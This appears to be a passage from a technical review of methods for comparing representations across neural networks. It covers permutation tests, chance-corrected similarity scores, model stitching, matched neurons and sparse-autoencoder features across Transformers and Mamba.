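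Many programs use b/K instead. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this produces too many false positives. Under the null hypothesis, b is equally likely to be any number from 0 to K. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, the result counts as significant if b is 0 or 1, which has a probability of 2/21, or 9.5%. With 1,000 shuffles, the false-positive rate falls to 5.1%, which is harmless in a single test.

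The error becomes serious when a study runs many tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will have a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene has an effect, and no correction for multiple tests can raise those values above zero. Comparing two 32-layer models involves 1,024 pairs of layers, so b/K with 1,000 shuffles would give about one p-value of zero by chance.

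According to *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), the formula with the added ones is exact when the shuffles all differ from one another and from the real pairing. If shuffles can repeat, the formula gives a value that is slightly too large, but repeats are extremely unlikely with 160 items.

With K shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1). Gabriel and colleagues used 2,000 shuffles, so their lowest possible value was 0.0005, however strong the agreement. This limit matters most when a study corrects for many tests. To reach a threshold of 0.05 divided by 1,024 layer pairs, an experimenter would need at least 20,479 shuffles for each pair.

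The test also assumes that the items are interchangeable if the models are unrelated. This assumption fails for groups of related items, such as tokens from the same sentence. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling such items only within their groups, or shuffling whole groups. An alignment map fitted on the test items needs to be refitted for every shuffle, because a flexible map can fit wrong pairs too.

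### Chance similarity and width

Shuffling is even more useful for a similarity index such as CKA, where no simple rule like 1/N gives the chance level. Gröger and colleagues show that this level depends on the width of the layers (the number of units in each).

Suppose two layers are unrelated, and their units are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1. Over n inputs, the covariance between a unit of one layer and a unit of the other averages 0, but its square averages 1/(n − 1). CKA's numerator is the sum of these squares over all pairs of units, so its expected value is d₁d₂/(n − 1) for layers of d₁ and d₂ units. If both layers have d units, dividing by CKA's denominator gives a chance level of approximately d/(n + d).

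Neighbour overlap has a different chance level. By chance, each of an input's k neighbours in one model is also a neighbour in the other with probability k/(n − 1). The expected number of shared neighbours is therefore k²/(n − 1), and dividing by k gives an expected overlap of k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width. The table compares the two chance levels for 1,024 inputs.

| Units in each layer | CKA by chance | Neighbour overlap by chance, k = 10 |
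|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |

CKA increases because random inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another in a very wide layer. Each input then resembles only itself in both layers, so the two tables of similarities are almost the same. Real activations usually vary mainly in a few directions, which makes the effect smaller. But when Gröger and colleagues compared image models of different widths on the same 1,024 images, the score needed to beat chance still rose with the models' combined width (correlation 0.88).

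Width also inflates CKA when two layers are related. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for random activations with a shared component and a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider, even if the true similarity is low. The chance level of Procrustes similarity also grew with width, while that of RSA stayed near zero.

### Taking the best of many layer pairs

Keeping only the highest score over all layer pairs, as Huh and colleagues did, also raises the chance level. The more layer pairs there are, the higher the best score will be by luck.

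Two 32-layer models have 1,024 layer pairs. With 160 items, the probability that a given pair of unrelated layers will produce five or more correct matches is only 0.35%. But if the 1,024 pairs were independent, at least one would reach five about 97% of the time, and the best pair would have five or six correct matches about 90% of the time. Reporting only the best pair could therefore show accuracy of five or six times the chance rate for unrelated models.

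Four or five extra correct matches raise accuracy a lot in a small pool but very little in a large one. Five matches are 16% of a pool of 32 items, but 0.06% of a pool of 8,192.

Actual layer pairs are not independent, because adjacent layers have similar activations, so the best score rises less than in this example. Gröger and colleagues derive an upper limit that holds without independence. The gap between this limit and the average score grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. Comparing two 80-layer models (6,400 pairs) instead of two 32-layer models (1,024 pairs) increases the gap by only about 12%.

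A permutation test can account for the selection of the best layer pair if it repeats that selection after every shuffle. Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all layers of one model, recalculate the whole table of scores and keep the maximum. Using one shuffle for all the layers preserves the similarity between adjacent layers. They then compare the real maximum with the maxima from the shuffles. In the example with independent pairs, six correct matches would have a p-value of about 0.0006 for a layer pair chosen in advance, but about 0.44 for the best of 1,024.

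Correcting each layer pair separately and then taking the best score still gives deeper models higher scores, as Gröger and colleagues found in simulations with unrelated models of 2 to 128 layers. Wolfram and Schein used a block bootstrap for a different question, scrambling the finished table to test where the high scores lie.

### The calibrated score

A p-value measures the evidence against chance, not how similar two models are. Gröger and colleagues therefore also report a calibrated score. They put the real score and the K shuffled scores in order and take a threshold τ near the top. With 200 shuffles and a significance level of 0.05, τ is the 191st of the 201 scores. The calibrated score is

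max((s − τ)/(s_max − τ), 0),

where s is the real score and s_max the highest score possible, usually 1. Anything at or below the threshold becomes 0, and perfect similarity remains 1. For example, a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 and a CKA of 0.84 with a threshold of 0.80 both become 0.20.

The calibrated score depends on the chosen significance level, but using 0.01 or 0.10 instead of 0.05 didn't change Gröger and colleagues' conclusions. They recommend at least 200 shuffles. For CKA and neighbour overlap, the shuffles take little computation because the experimenter can calculate the similarities within each model once and relabel them for each shuffle.

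### Do models still converge?

Gröger and colleagues used calibrated scores to retest Huh and colleagues' claim that models converge as they improve, even when some process text and others process images. They compared 12 language models with 17 image models on 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia, and kept the best layer pair for each of the 204 model combinations.

The table shows how strongly the scores correlated with the language models' ability before and after calibration. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of 48 combinations.

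| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| CKA with a formula that corrects its bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the trend in global measures such as CKA largely disappears, although there are still correlations of 0.35 to 0.45. The trend in neighbour overlap remained, so they propose a narrower claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis: as models improve, they increasingly agree on which inputs are close to one another.

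The calibration was a much harder test for CKA than for neighbour overlap. Chance contributes only about 0.01 to the overlap of any one layer pair, whatever the width, so calibration had little to remove. The result shows that width and depth did not produce the trend in neighbour overlap, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

Some global similarity also remained after calibration. All 204 combinations beat chance on both kinds of measure, most with a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. That is too high for a single combination to pass a correction for 204 tests on its own. Gröger and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which compares the j-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × j/204, so at least nine combinations had to reach the minimum before any could pass.

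They also tried RBF CKA with a very small σ, which makes the score depend on the exact distances between close neighbours. The raw scores were near 1, but the calibrated scores were about zero and most combinations did not beat chance. The same inputs were neighbours across models, but the distances between them differed.

### Agreement on links and agreement on distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objects that comparing neighbour overlap with CKA changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities, so either difference could explain CKA's weaker trend.

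They separated the two with a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they built a minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. For example, if points lie at 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 on a line, each point's two nearest neighbours are in its own group of three, so neighbour overlap with k = 2 contains no information about how the groups connect. The tree does, because it must include the link from 2 to 8 that joins them.

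Two unrelated trees over the same n inputs share about two links by chance, whatever the value of n. Each tree has n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 possible links, so a link in one tree is also in the other with probability 2/n, and the expected number of shared links is 2(n − 1)/n.

The study by You and colleagues used the same 204 combinations and calibration as Gröger and colleagues. Tree overlap was above chance for all of the combinations, and better models generally had more overlap. They conclude that models also converge in global structure, as long as the measure counts only which inputs are linked.

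It is debatable how global this measure is. If no two distances are equal, the tree links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of the links connect nearest neighbours. This probably helps explain why the tree scores followed neighbour overlap so closely (rank correlation 0.968). Counting only the remaining links would better test agreement beyond local neighbourhoods.

You and colleagues then required the distances to agree as well. They divided each model's distances by the 90th percentile of its distances, to put them on a common scale, and gave each shared neighbour or link a weight of

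exp(−|log D_A − log D_B|/τ),

where D_A and D_B are its lengths in the two models. Here τ sets how strict the comparison is, and is unrelated to the threshold in the calibrated score. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 for τ = 0.01.

With τ = 0.1, the calibrated scores fell to 39% of the plain neighbour overlap and 35% of the plain tree overlap. With τ = 0.01, they fell to 6% and 5%. Stricter weights lower any score, so this decrease alone is little evidence for or against convergence. The link between model size and similarity also weakened, which is more informative. The table gives the average rank correlation between size and similarity within each model family.

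| Model size and measure | Distances ignored | τ = 1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, neighbours | 0.913 | 0.735 | 0.269 | 0.293 |
| Language models, tree | 0.770 | 0.645 | 0.353 | 0.128 |
| Image models, neighbours | 0.755 | 0.775 | 0.623 | 0.363 |
| Image models, tree | 0.889 | 0.850 | 0.590 | −0.174 |

You et al. tested the four declines from τ = 1 to τ = 0.0001 with another permutation test, which reassigned model sizes within each family. All four were significant. For image models and tree overlap, the p-value was 0.000016, or two of the 124,416 possible reassignments.

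Both studies find that models are more consistent in which inputs are close than in the distances between them. The studies reach different conclusions about whether this consistency extends beyond local neighbourhoods. Both studies used the same images, captions and models, so the second is not an independent replication of the first. However, You et al. found the same pattern in 143 pairings of a video or image model with a language model, tested on video clips.

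### What a score above chance rules out

Shuffling breaks every connection between an item in one model and the same item in the other, including trivial ones. A score above the permutation null is therefore evidence only that the two representations are related in some way. For example, the five models in Gabriel and colleagues' study agreed far beyond chance at the embedding layer, but shared words are enough to explain that. Shuffling also doesn't remove the similarity between networks that comes from their inputs, which Cui and colleagues' correction to CKA is meant to address.

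A small similarity can also have a low p-value. At the strictest setting that You and colleagues tried, 183 of the 204 combinations still scored above chance on shared neighbours, although the average calibrated score was only 0.08% of its value without distances. Gabriel and colleagues found significant agreement on distances at every depth, but the rank correlation was only 0.33 to 0.45 in the middle layers.

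Ruling out a trivial explanation requires testing it directly. Gabriel and colleagues checked whether their models simply grouped texts by length or by how rare the words were. Differences in length and rarity correlated only weakly with the models' distances between texts, below 0.10 in four models and at most 0.18 in OLMo, which is too weak to explain the agreement between models. Shuffling texts only within groups of similar texts would be a stricter check, because the feature that defines the groups could not explain any remaining agreement.

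## What a correct match shows about mechanism

A mechanistic claim describes the internal steps by which a network computes its output. If two models compute an answer in the same way, they should have corresponding activations that an experimenter can match. A failed match therefore counts against the claim that they compute it in the same way, but a successful match may have other explanations.

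A program that multiplies 3 by 4 and one that adds 3 four times both arrive at 12, but only the second passes through 6 and 9. Similarly, two networks can have matching representations at one layer but compute them differently. Matches at several successive layers rule out some of these possible differences.

How strongly a match supports a claim depends on how likely the match would be if the claim were false. Suppose a researcher gives a claim a probability of 0.3, and a match has a probability of 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, a match raises the probability of the claim to 0.285/(0.285 + 0.42), or 0.40, and a failure lowers it to 0.05. If better controls reduce the 0.6 to 0.1, a match raises the probability to 0.80. These invented numbers show why a poorly controlled test can refute a claim much more easily than support it.

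### Rival explanations and their controls

| Rival explanation | How it produces a match | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Shared input statistics | Both models respond to obvious differences between inputs, such as topic or length | Hard candidates that have these features in common |
| Shared tokenizer | Both models preserve the identity of the same tokens | Many occurrences of one token as candidates, or models with different tokenizers |
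| Architecture alone | Random weights already keep different inputs apart | Untrained networks of the same design |
| Flexible map | The map has enough free weights to fit almost any pairing | Held-out data, and refitting the map on shuffled labels |
| Little change between layers | Activations hardly change with depth, so many layers match | Comparisons with the wrong layers |

Simple statistics of the input can explain much of the behaviour that language models share. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) analysed over 1,400 saved training stages of language models, including Transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models (a recurrent design). Three quantities explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' behaviour on individual words: the word's frequency, its probability given the few words before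 it, and its similarity in meaning to the context. The study measured behaviour rather than activations, but if models with such different architectures respond alike to word frequency, their activations may match for the same reason.

Holding out texts doesn't exclude the trivial explanations. Suppose the texts in a study contain V different tokens, and two untrained models each assign every token a random vector with more than V dimensions. The V vectors in model A are almost certainly linearly independent, so some linear map takes each of them exactly to its counterpart in model B. The same map takes the average of any text's token vectors in A to the corresponding average in B. With enough texts to fit this map, an experimenter could perfectly identify new texts made of the same tokens, although neither model has learned anything. Running the test on untrained networks would expose this,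 as would testing on texts made of tokens that weren't used to fit the map.

Shuffled labels can exclude luck and a flexible map, but not trivial correspondences such as shared words.

When a claim names a particular layer, it is important to compare that layer with non-corresponding layers of the other model too. If layer 12 of one model matches every layer of another equally well, the match is not evidence that any computation finishes at a particular depth.

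### Testing one claim

Suppose model A has 24 layers, model B has 36, and the claim is that B reaches the same state at layer 18 that A reaches at layer 12. This state supposedly encodes who did what in a sentence. Almost any result could fit a loose version of this claim, so the experimenter first has to fix the layers, the token position, the kind of map and the inputs.

Suitable inputs are sentences such as "Anna told Ben that Carl had won". The three names can appear in six orders, giving six sentences with the same words but different meanings. Suppose the experimenter writes 1,000 such sets with varying names and verbs, and records the activation at the last token of every sentence. They fit a linear map from A to B on 800 sets and test it on the other 200, using the six sentences of each set as the candidate pool.

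Chance is 1/6, or 17%, and a map that preserves only which words a sentence contains would do no better. A map that also preserves which name comes last would narrow the six candidates to two and score 50%. An accuracy of 50% is therefore far above chance but too low to support the claim.

The claim predicts three results:

- Accuracy from layer 12 of A to layer 18 of B is well above 50% on the held-out sets.
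- Accuracy is clearly lower when the experimenter uses much earlier or later layers of B.
- Accuracy is also much lower for untrained versions of both models, and for maps refitted on shuffled labels.

The experiment also needs a comparison that should succeed, such as matching layer 12 between two training runs of model A. If this fails, the test is too weak for a failed match between A and B to show that their representations differ.

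| Result from A to B, if the two runs of A match well | What follows |
|---|---|
| Near 17% at layer 18 | The claim is false for states that this kind of map can carry over |
| High at layer 10 but low at layer 18 | B may reach a similar state, but not where the claim places it |
| High at every layer | Both models preserve the order of the names, but the match doesn't single out layer 18 |
| High near layer 18 only, and low for untrained models | The claim survives |

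A match can fail even when the models solve the task the same way. Model B might keep the information at another token, spread it over several tokens, or encode it in a way that no linear map can reproduce. The failure shows only that at least one assumption is wrong, either that the models solve the task the same way or one of the experimenter's assumptions about where and how to look.

If the match succeeds, the experimenter can then test whether B uses the matched state. They could give B the sentence followed by the question "Who won?" and, while B processes the sentence, replace its layer 18 activation with a mapped activation from A for "Anna told Carl that Ben had won". If B uses the state as claimed, its answer should change from Carl to Ben. As a control, substituting a mapped activation for the original sentence should leave the answer unchanged.

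This intervention can give misleading results. B may still read the names from earlier tokens, so replacing one activation would not change the answer. The mapped activation might also be unlike anything B normally produces, so the answer could change only because the replacement disrupted B's computation. The same problem has come up in work on joining whole networks.

### Joining half of one network to half of another

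In model stitching, the experimenter runs an input through the first layers of network A, passes the resulting activation through a small connecting layer, and feeds the output into the remaining layers of network B. Both halves stay fixed and only the connecting layer is free to change. If R is the part taken from A, T the part taken from B and S the connecting layer, the stitched network computes

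F(x) = T(S(R(x))).

If F performs nearly as well as B, B's later layers can function with A's activations. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, call this functional similarity, as opposed to the geometric similarity measured by indices such as CKA.

Each stitched pair of convolutional networks had the same architecture but different starting weights. Tiny-10 (the ten-layer network from the 2019 layer test) and ResNet-20 classified CIFAR-10 images, while Inception V1 predicted 40 attributes of celebrities' faces. The connecting layer applied the same linear map at every position of the image, so it could recombine the units but not move information between positions.

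Task loss matching trains this map so that the whole stitched network reproduces B's outputs. Direct matching instead fits A's activations to B's by least squares, without using the outputs.

With task loss matching, the stitched ResNet-20 networks performed almost as well as the originals at most layers. Stitching after the first convolutional layer gave the worst results, but accuracy was still 80% of B's. Direct matching worked fairly well at nearly every layer of Tiny-10 and at several layers of ResNet-20, but accuracy collapsed at some other layers.

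Direct matching can fail because it treats all errors of the same size alike. Suppose B's activations are (10, 1) for cats and (10, −1) for dogs, and its later layers use only the sign of the second number. A map that gets the first number right but sets the second to 0 loses only 1/101, or about 1%, of the total squared length. The stitched network could not distinguish cats from dogs, however, so task loss matching would penalise this map heavily.

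Csiszárik and colleagues also found that low geometric similarity doesn't imply different function. They stitched a trained network to itself with a connecting layer that initially changed nothing. They then trained this layer to lower the CKA between its output and the original activations while keeping the network accurate. CKA fell below 0.7, but accuracy stayed essentially the same. By comparison, CKA after stitching separately trained networks averaged 0.92 for ResNet and 0.88 for Tiny-10. A CKA of 0.7 is therefore not enough to show that two networks compute differently.

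### Fitting to the task or to the activations

Balogh and Jelasity (2025) argued in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* that task loss matching is an unreliable measure of similarity. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small image Transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10 and used stitching in an identification test. For each layer, they checked whether the most similar layer was the same layer of the same network, or the layer in the same position in another network.

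The table gives the percentage of correct matches. Direct matching appears twice because Balogh and Jelasity scored it both by the accuracy of the stitched network and by the remaining distance between the activations.

| Measure | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Different networks, ResNet-18 | Different networks, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
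| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |
| Procrustes distance | 100 | 100 | 19.2 | 18.3 |
| PWCCA | 100 | 100 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| Chance | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

Direct matching automatically gets a perfect score within one network, because every layer is at distance zero from itself. Failing this test is more serious, although exact scoring exaggerates the failure somewhat, because many stitched networks were almost exactly as accurate as the original and tiny differences in accuracy often decided which layer ranked first.

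But near-ties between adjacent layers can't explain all the errors. In one ResNet-18 experiment, Balogh and Jelasity used a connecting layer to feed the output of the eighth and last block back in after the first block. The stitched network kept essentially all of the original's accuracy. By the last block, the network has largely sorted the images into ten classes, so the connecting layer probably only had to turn each class into some pattern that the later blocks would classify correctly, whether or not it resembled a normal first-block activation.

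To check this, Balogh and Jelasity trained detectors to distinguish a layer's normal activations from unusual ones. They report the area under the curve, which is 0.5 if a detector can't distinguish the stitched activations from normal ones and 1 if it separates them completely. The area was 1.00 for the connection from the eighth block to the first and 0.55 for the first block stitched to itself. Task loss matching produced unusual activations for most pairs of layers, and sometimes even when a layer was stitched to itself. When direct matching gave high accuracy, the activations looked normal.

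Task loss matching tests whether A's activations contain information that B's later layers can use after a linear map, while direct matching tests whether the map reproduces B's own activations. The claim that B reaches A's state therefore needs direct matching. Task loss matching can still help refute the claim because, as Balogh and Jelasity note, it can provide evidence that two layers are not functionally similar. If the experimenter trains the connecting layer on the task and the stitched network still fails, A's activations probably lack something that B needs. This evidence isn't conclusive, because training can also stop at a poor solution.

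Direct matching often fails to identify the corresponding layer in Transformers. In ViT-Ti, it succeeded in only 11.9% of cases when scored by accuracy, barely above chance, and in no more than 34.8% with any measure. Neighbouring Transformer layers may be so interchangeable that a precise claim about layers 12 and 18 is hard to test by stitching.

### Similarity and transfer in five pairs of language models

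The LessWrong post *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families* compared geometric similarity with a functional test in language models. It used four pairs of models from different families (Llama with Pythia at two sizes, Gemma with Qwen, and Llama with Gemma) and one pair from the same family (Llama-3.2-1B with Llama-3.2-3B). It measured geometric similarity with a form of CKA, corrected so that unrelated models score about zero on average.

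Across 10,000 texts and nine depths per model, the best pair of layers in each cross-family comparison had a similarity of 0.18 to 0.22. None of 500 shuffles did as well, even when the test chose the best layers again for each shuffle. The two Llama models reached 0.91 at their first layers, where a shared tokenizer and similar token vectors could account for most of the similarity. Their final layers had a similarity of 0.89.

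The functional test applied a linear classifier trained on one model's activations to activations from another model, converted by a linear map fitted on general text. Between the Llama models, the classifier separated sports news from other news with 97% accuracy, compared with 98.6% for a classifier trained directly on the larger model. From Gemma to Qwen, accuracy was 71% for sports, 64% for toxic text and about 50%, or chance, for the sentiment of film reviews.

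The post concludes that models from different families share only broad features of language and meaning at this scale. The evidence for a link between similarity and transfer is thin, since the author tested transfer on only two of the five pairs. Similarity and transfer were both high in one pair and both low in the other, but the pairs also differed in tokenizer and family.

Some details also need caution. A map fitted on the sports texts themselves did worse from Gemma to Qwen (50%) than one fitted on general text (71%), which suggests overfitting. The post gives two different accuracies for sentiment between the two Llama models, about 75% in one place and 66.7% in another.

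The next-token prediction result is the hardest to interpret. From Gemma to Qwen, the transferred classifier was right only 4.9% of the time, but the post estimates that even perfect transfer would reach only 10.3%, because the two models rarely agreed on the next token. Yet separate classifiers were right 66.8% of the time for Gemma and 75.3% for Qwen. If these figures refer to the same points in the same texts, both classifiers must have been right, and therefore in agreement, at least 42% of the time. A likely explanation is that the two tokenizers split the texts differently, so the experiment compared predictions at different points. The 4.9% is therefore weak evidence that the models represent text differently.

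The classifier, like Brunner and colleagues' map for BERT, only reads activations, so even a successful transfer would not have shown that the second model uses the information. Stitching feeds the mapped activations back into a network, so it at least tests whether the later layers can use them.

### Neurons that match across models

Many mechanistic claims concern single neurons or features rather than whole layers. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) searched for corresponding neurons in four families of language models (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5), with models ranging from roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. For each pair of models, they correlated the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other over about 10 million tokens. They kept only pairs in which each neuron was the other's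 closest match, and called these Rosetta Neurons.

Because the models split text differently, Dravid and colleagues aligned the activations at the points where both tokenizers place a boundary. If one model splits a word into "north" and "eastern" and another into "nor" and "theastern", the splits share only the start and end of the word, so each neuron's activations are averaged over the whole word. This lets researchers compare models with different tokenizers, although it can blur differences within a word.

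The number of matched neurons rose with model size, roughly in proportion to the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, going from 40,000 to 2 million neurons multiplies the number of matches by about 10, while the share of neurons with a match falls to about a fifth of its earlier value.

A mutual match alone is weak evidence, because the most highly correlated pair of neurons between any two models is always a mutual match. If all the correlations were independent, about half the neurons would have a mutual match by chance, since each of the N² pairs would have a 1/(2N − 1) chance of being the highest in both its row and its column. Real correlations are far from independent, so the baseline has to come from an experiment. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled the text positions in one model, only about 20 to 100 matches remained, and the number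 did not increase steadily with model size. Untrained networks also produced very few matches. These controls make it unlikely that architecture or the matching procedure produced the trend.

Correct matches don't rule out shared input statistics as an explanation, since neurons in two models could both respond to a common word. But Dravid and colleagues found that the matched neurons became more selective in larger models and responded more often to code and mathematics. In one test, a matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B distinguished JavaScript functions from those in other programming languages almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.98. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, little better than the 0.06 for random selection.

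This is good evidence that the matched neuron detects JavaScript, at least in this case. It doesn't show that Pythia relies on the neuron when it writes or predicts JavaScript. To test that, an experimenter could set the neuron's activation to zero and check whether Pythia's predictions get worse on JavaScript but not on other languages. Dravid and colleagues also caution against assuming that these neurons account for all shared computation, because some of it may take place in attention heads or in groups of neurons with no individual counterparts.

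### Features in Pythia and Mamba

Two models can hold some of the same information even if their individual neurons don't match. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared Pythia-160M, a Transformer, with Mamba-130M, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. It found almost no similarity between the models' neurons.

Wang and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that approximate an activation as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, called a feature, often responds to something recognisable, such as a particular word or topic. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on each layer of both models. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature whose activations correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens.

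| Comparison with Pythia's features | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
| Features of Mamba | 0.74 |
| Features of another Pythia model with a different random seed | 0.76 |
| Features from a second set of autoencoders on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |

The lower two rows are upper benchmarks. A correlation of 1 is unrealistic because even on the same model, a second set of autoencoders doesn't find exactly the same features. Replacing Pythia with Mamba lowered the average correlation by only 0.02 more than changing the random seed did. Matching features also tended to be at similar relative depths. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, and a feature from layer l of Pythia most often had its best match around layer 2l of Mamba.

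More than 30% of Pythia's features had a match with a correlation above 0.95, but many of these matches may show only that both models encode the current token. Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same collection of text, the Pile. Wang and colleagues inspected the best matches and found that features with correlations close to 1 mostly responded to individual tokens, such as a punctuation mark or part of a word. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8.

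The comparison with a second Pythia model measures how much the change of architecture matters. It doesn't rule out the shared tokenizer as an explanation for the matches, because the second Pythia model uses it too. Training autoencoders on untrained versions of Pythia and Mamba would help show how many matches depend on learning. A harder test would compare only features that respond to a token in some contexts but not in others.

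### Intervening on the computation

Starting with matching takes less compute than starting with interventions. Gabriel and colleagues compared five language models on a laptop, whereas Balogh and Jelasity used more than 1.5 years of GPU time, much of it to train networks and detectors for their stitching experiments. A well-controlled matching test can rule out a specific claim if the match fails, or narrow down which layers or features to intervene on if it succeeds. But only an intervention can show that a model uses the matched state.

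Wang and colleagues carried out such an intervention on a computation called induction. When a text contains a token A followed by B, and A appears again later, language models often predict B. Earlier research traced this in Transformers to two attention heads working together. One head records at each token which token came before it. When A appears again, the other finds the token that followed A the first time, which is B, and copies it.

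Mamba has no attention heads, so Wang and colleagues used path patching to find out how it does the same thing. They ran the model on the original text and on a corrupted version with a different token in place of B. They then replaced selected activations in the original run with those from the corrupted run, let the change spread only along chosen paths, and measured how much the model's score for B fell.

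1. Replacing the running state just before the second A had the largest effect at layer 17, a smaller effect at layer 20 and little effect at most other layers.
2. Within layer 17, the information about B entered the state mainly at the token after B.
3. Replacing the layer's inputs at either A or B also lowered the score strongly. A local operation that mixes neighbouring tokens combines the two and passes them on to the state.

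Wang and colleagues conclude that both models use the same basic algorithm: combine two adjacent tokens, store the result, and retrieve it when the first token appears again. However, Mamba writes the information about the second token one position late. The researchers call this the off-by-one motif and don't know what purpose it serves, if any.

A matching test could easily mislead here, whether or not it finds a match. An experimenter who looked for the stored information only at B's position might find no match and wrongly conclude that Mamba uses a different algorithm. Finding matching features for A and B would still not show where Mamba combines the two tokens, or whether it uses the result to predict B.

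The comparison is also somewhat indirect, because Wang and colleagues intervened on Mamba and compared the result with the known account of Transformers. They acknowledge that they did not quantify the similarity between the two circuits. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* makes a more direct comparison by studying how several Transformers, from different families and with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, compare two numbers. This task is simple enough for clean interventions in each model.
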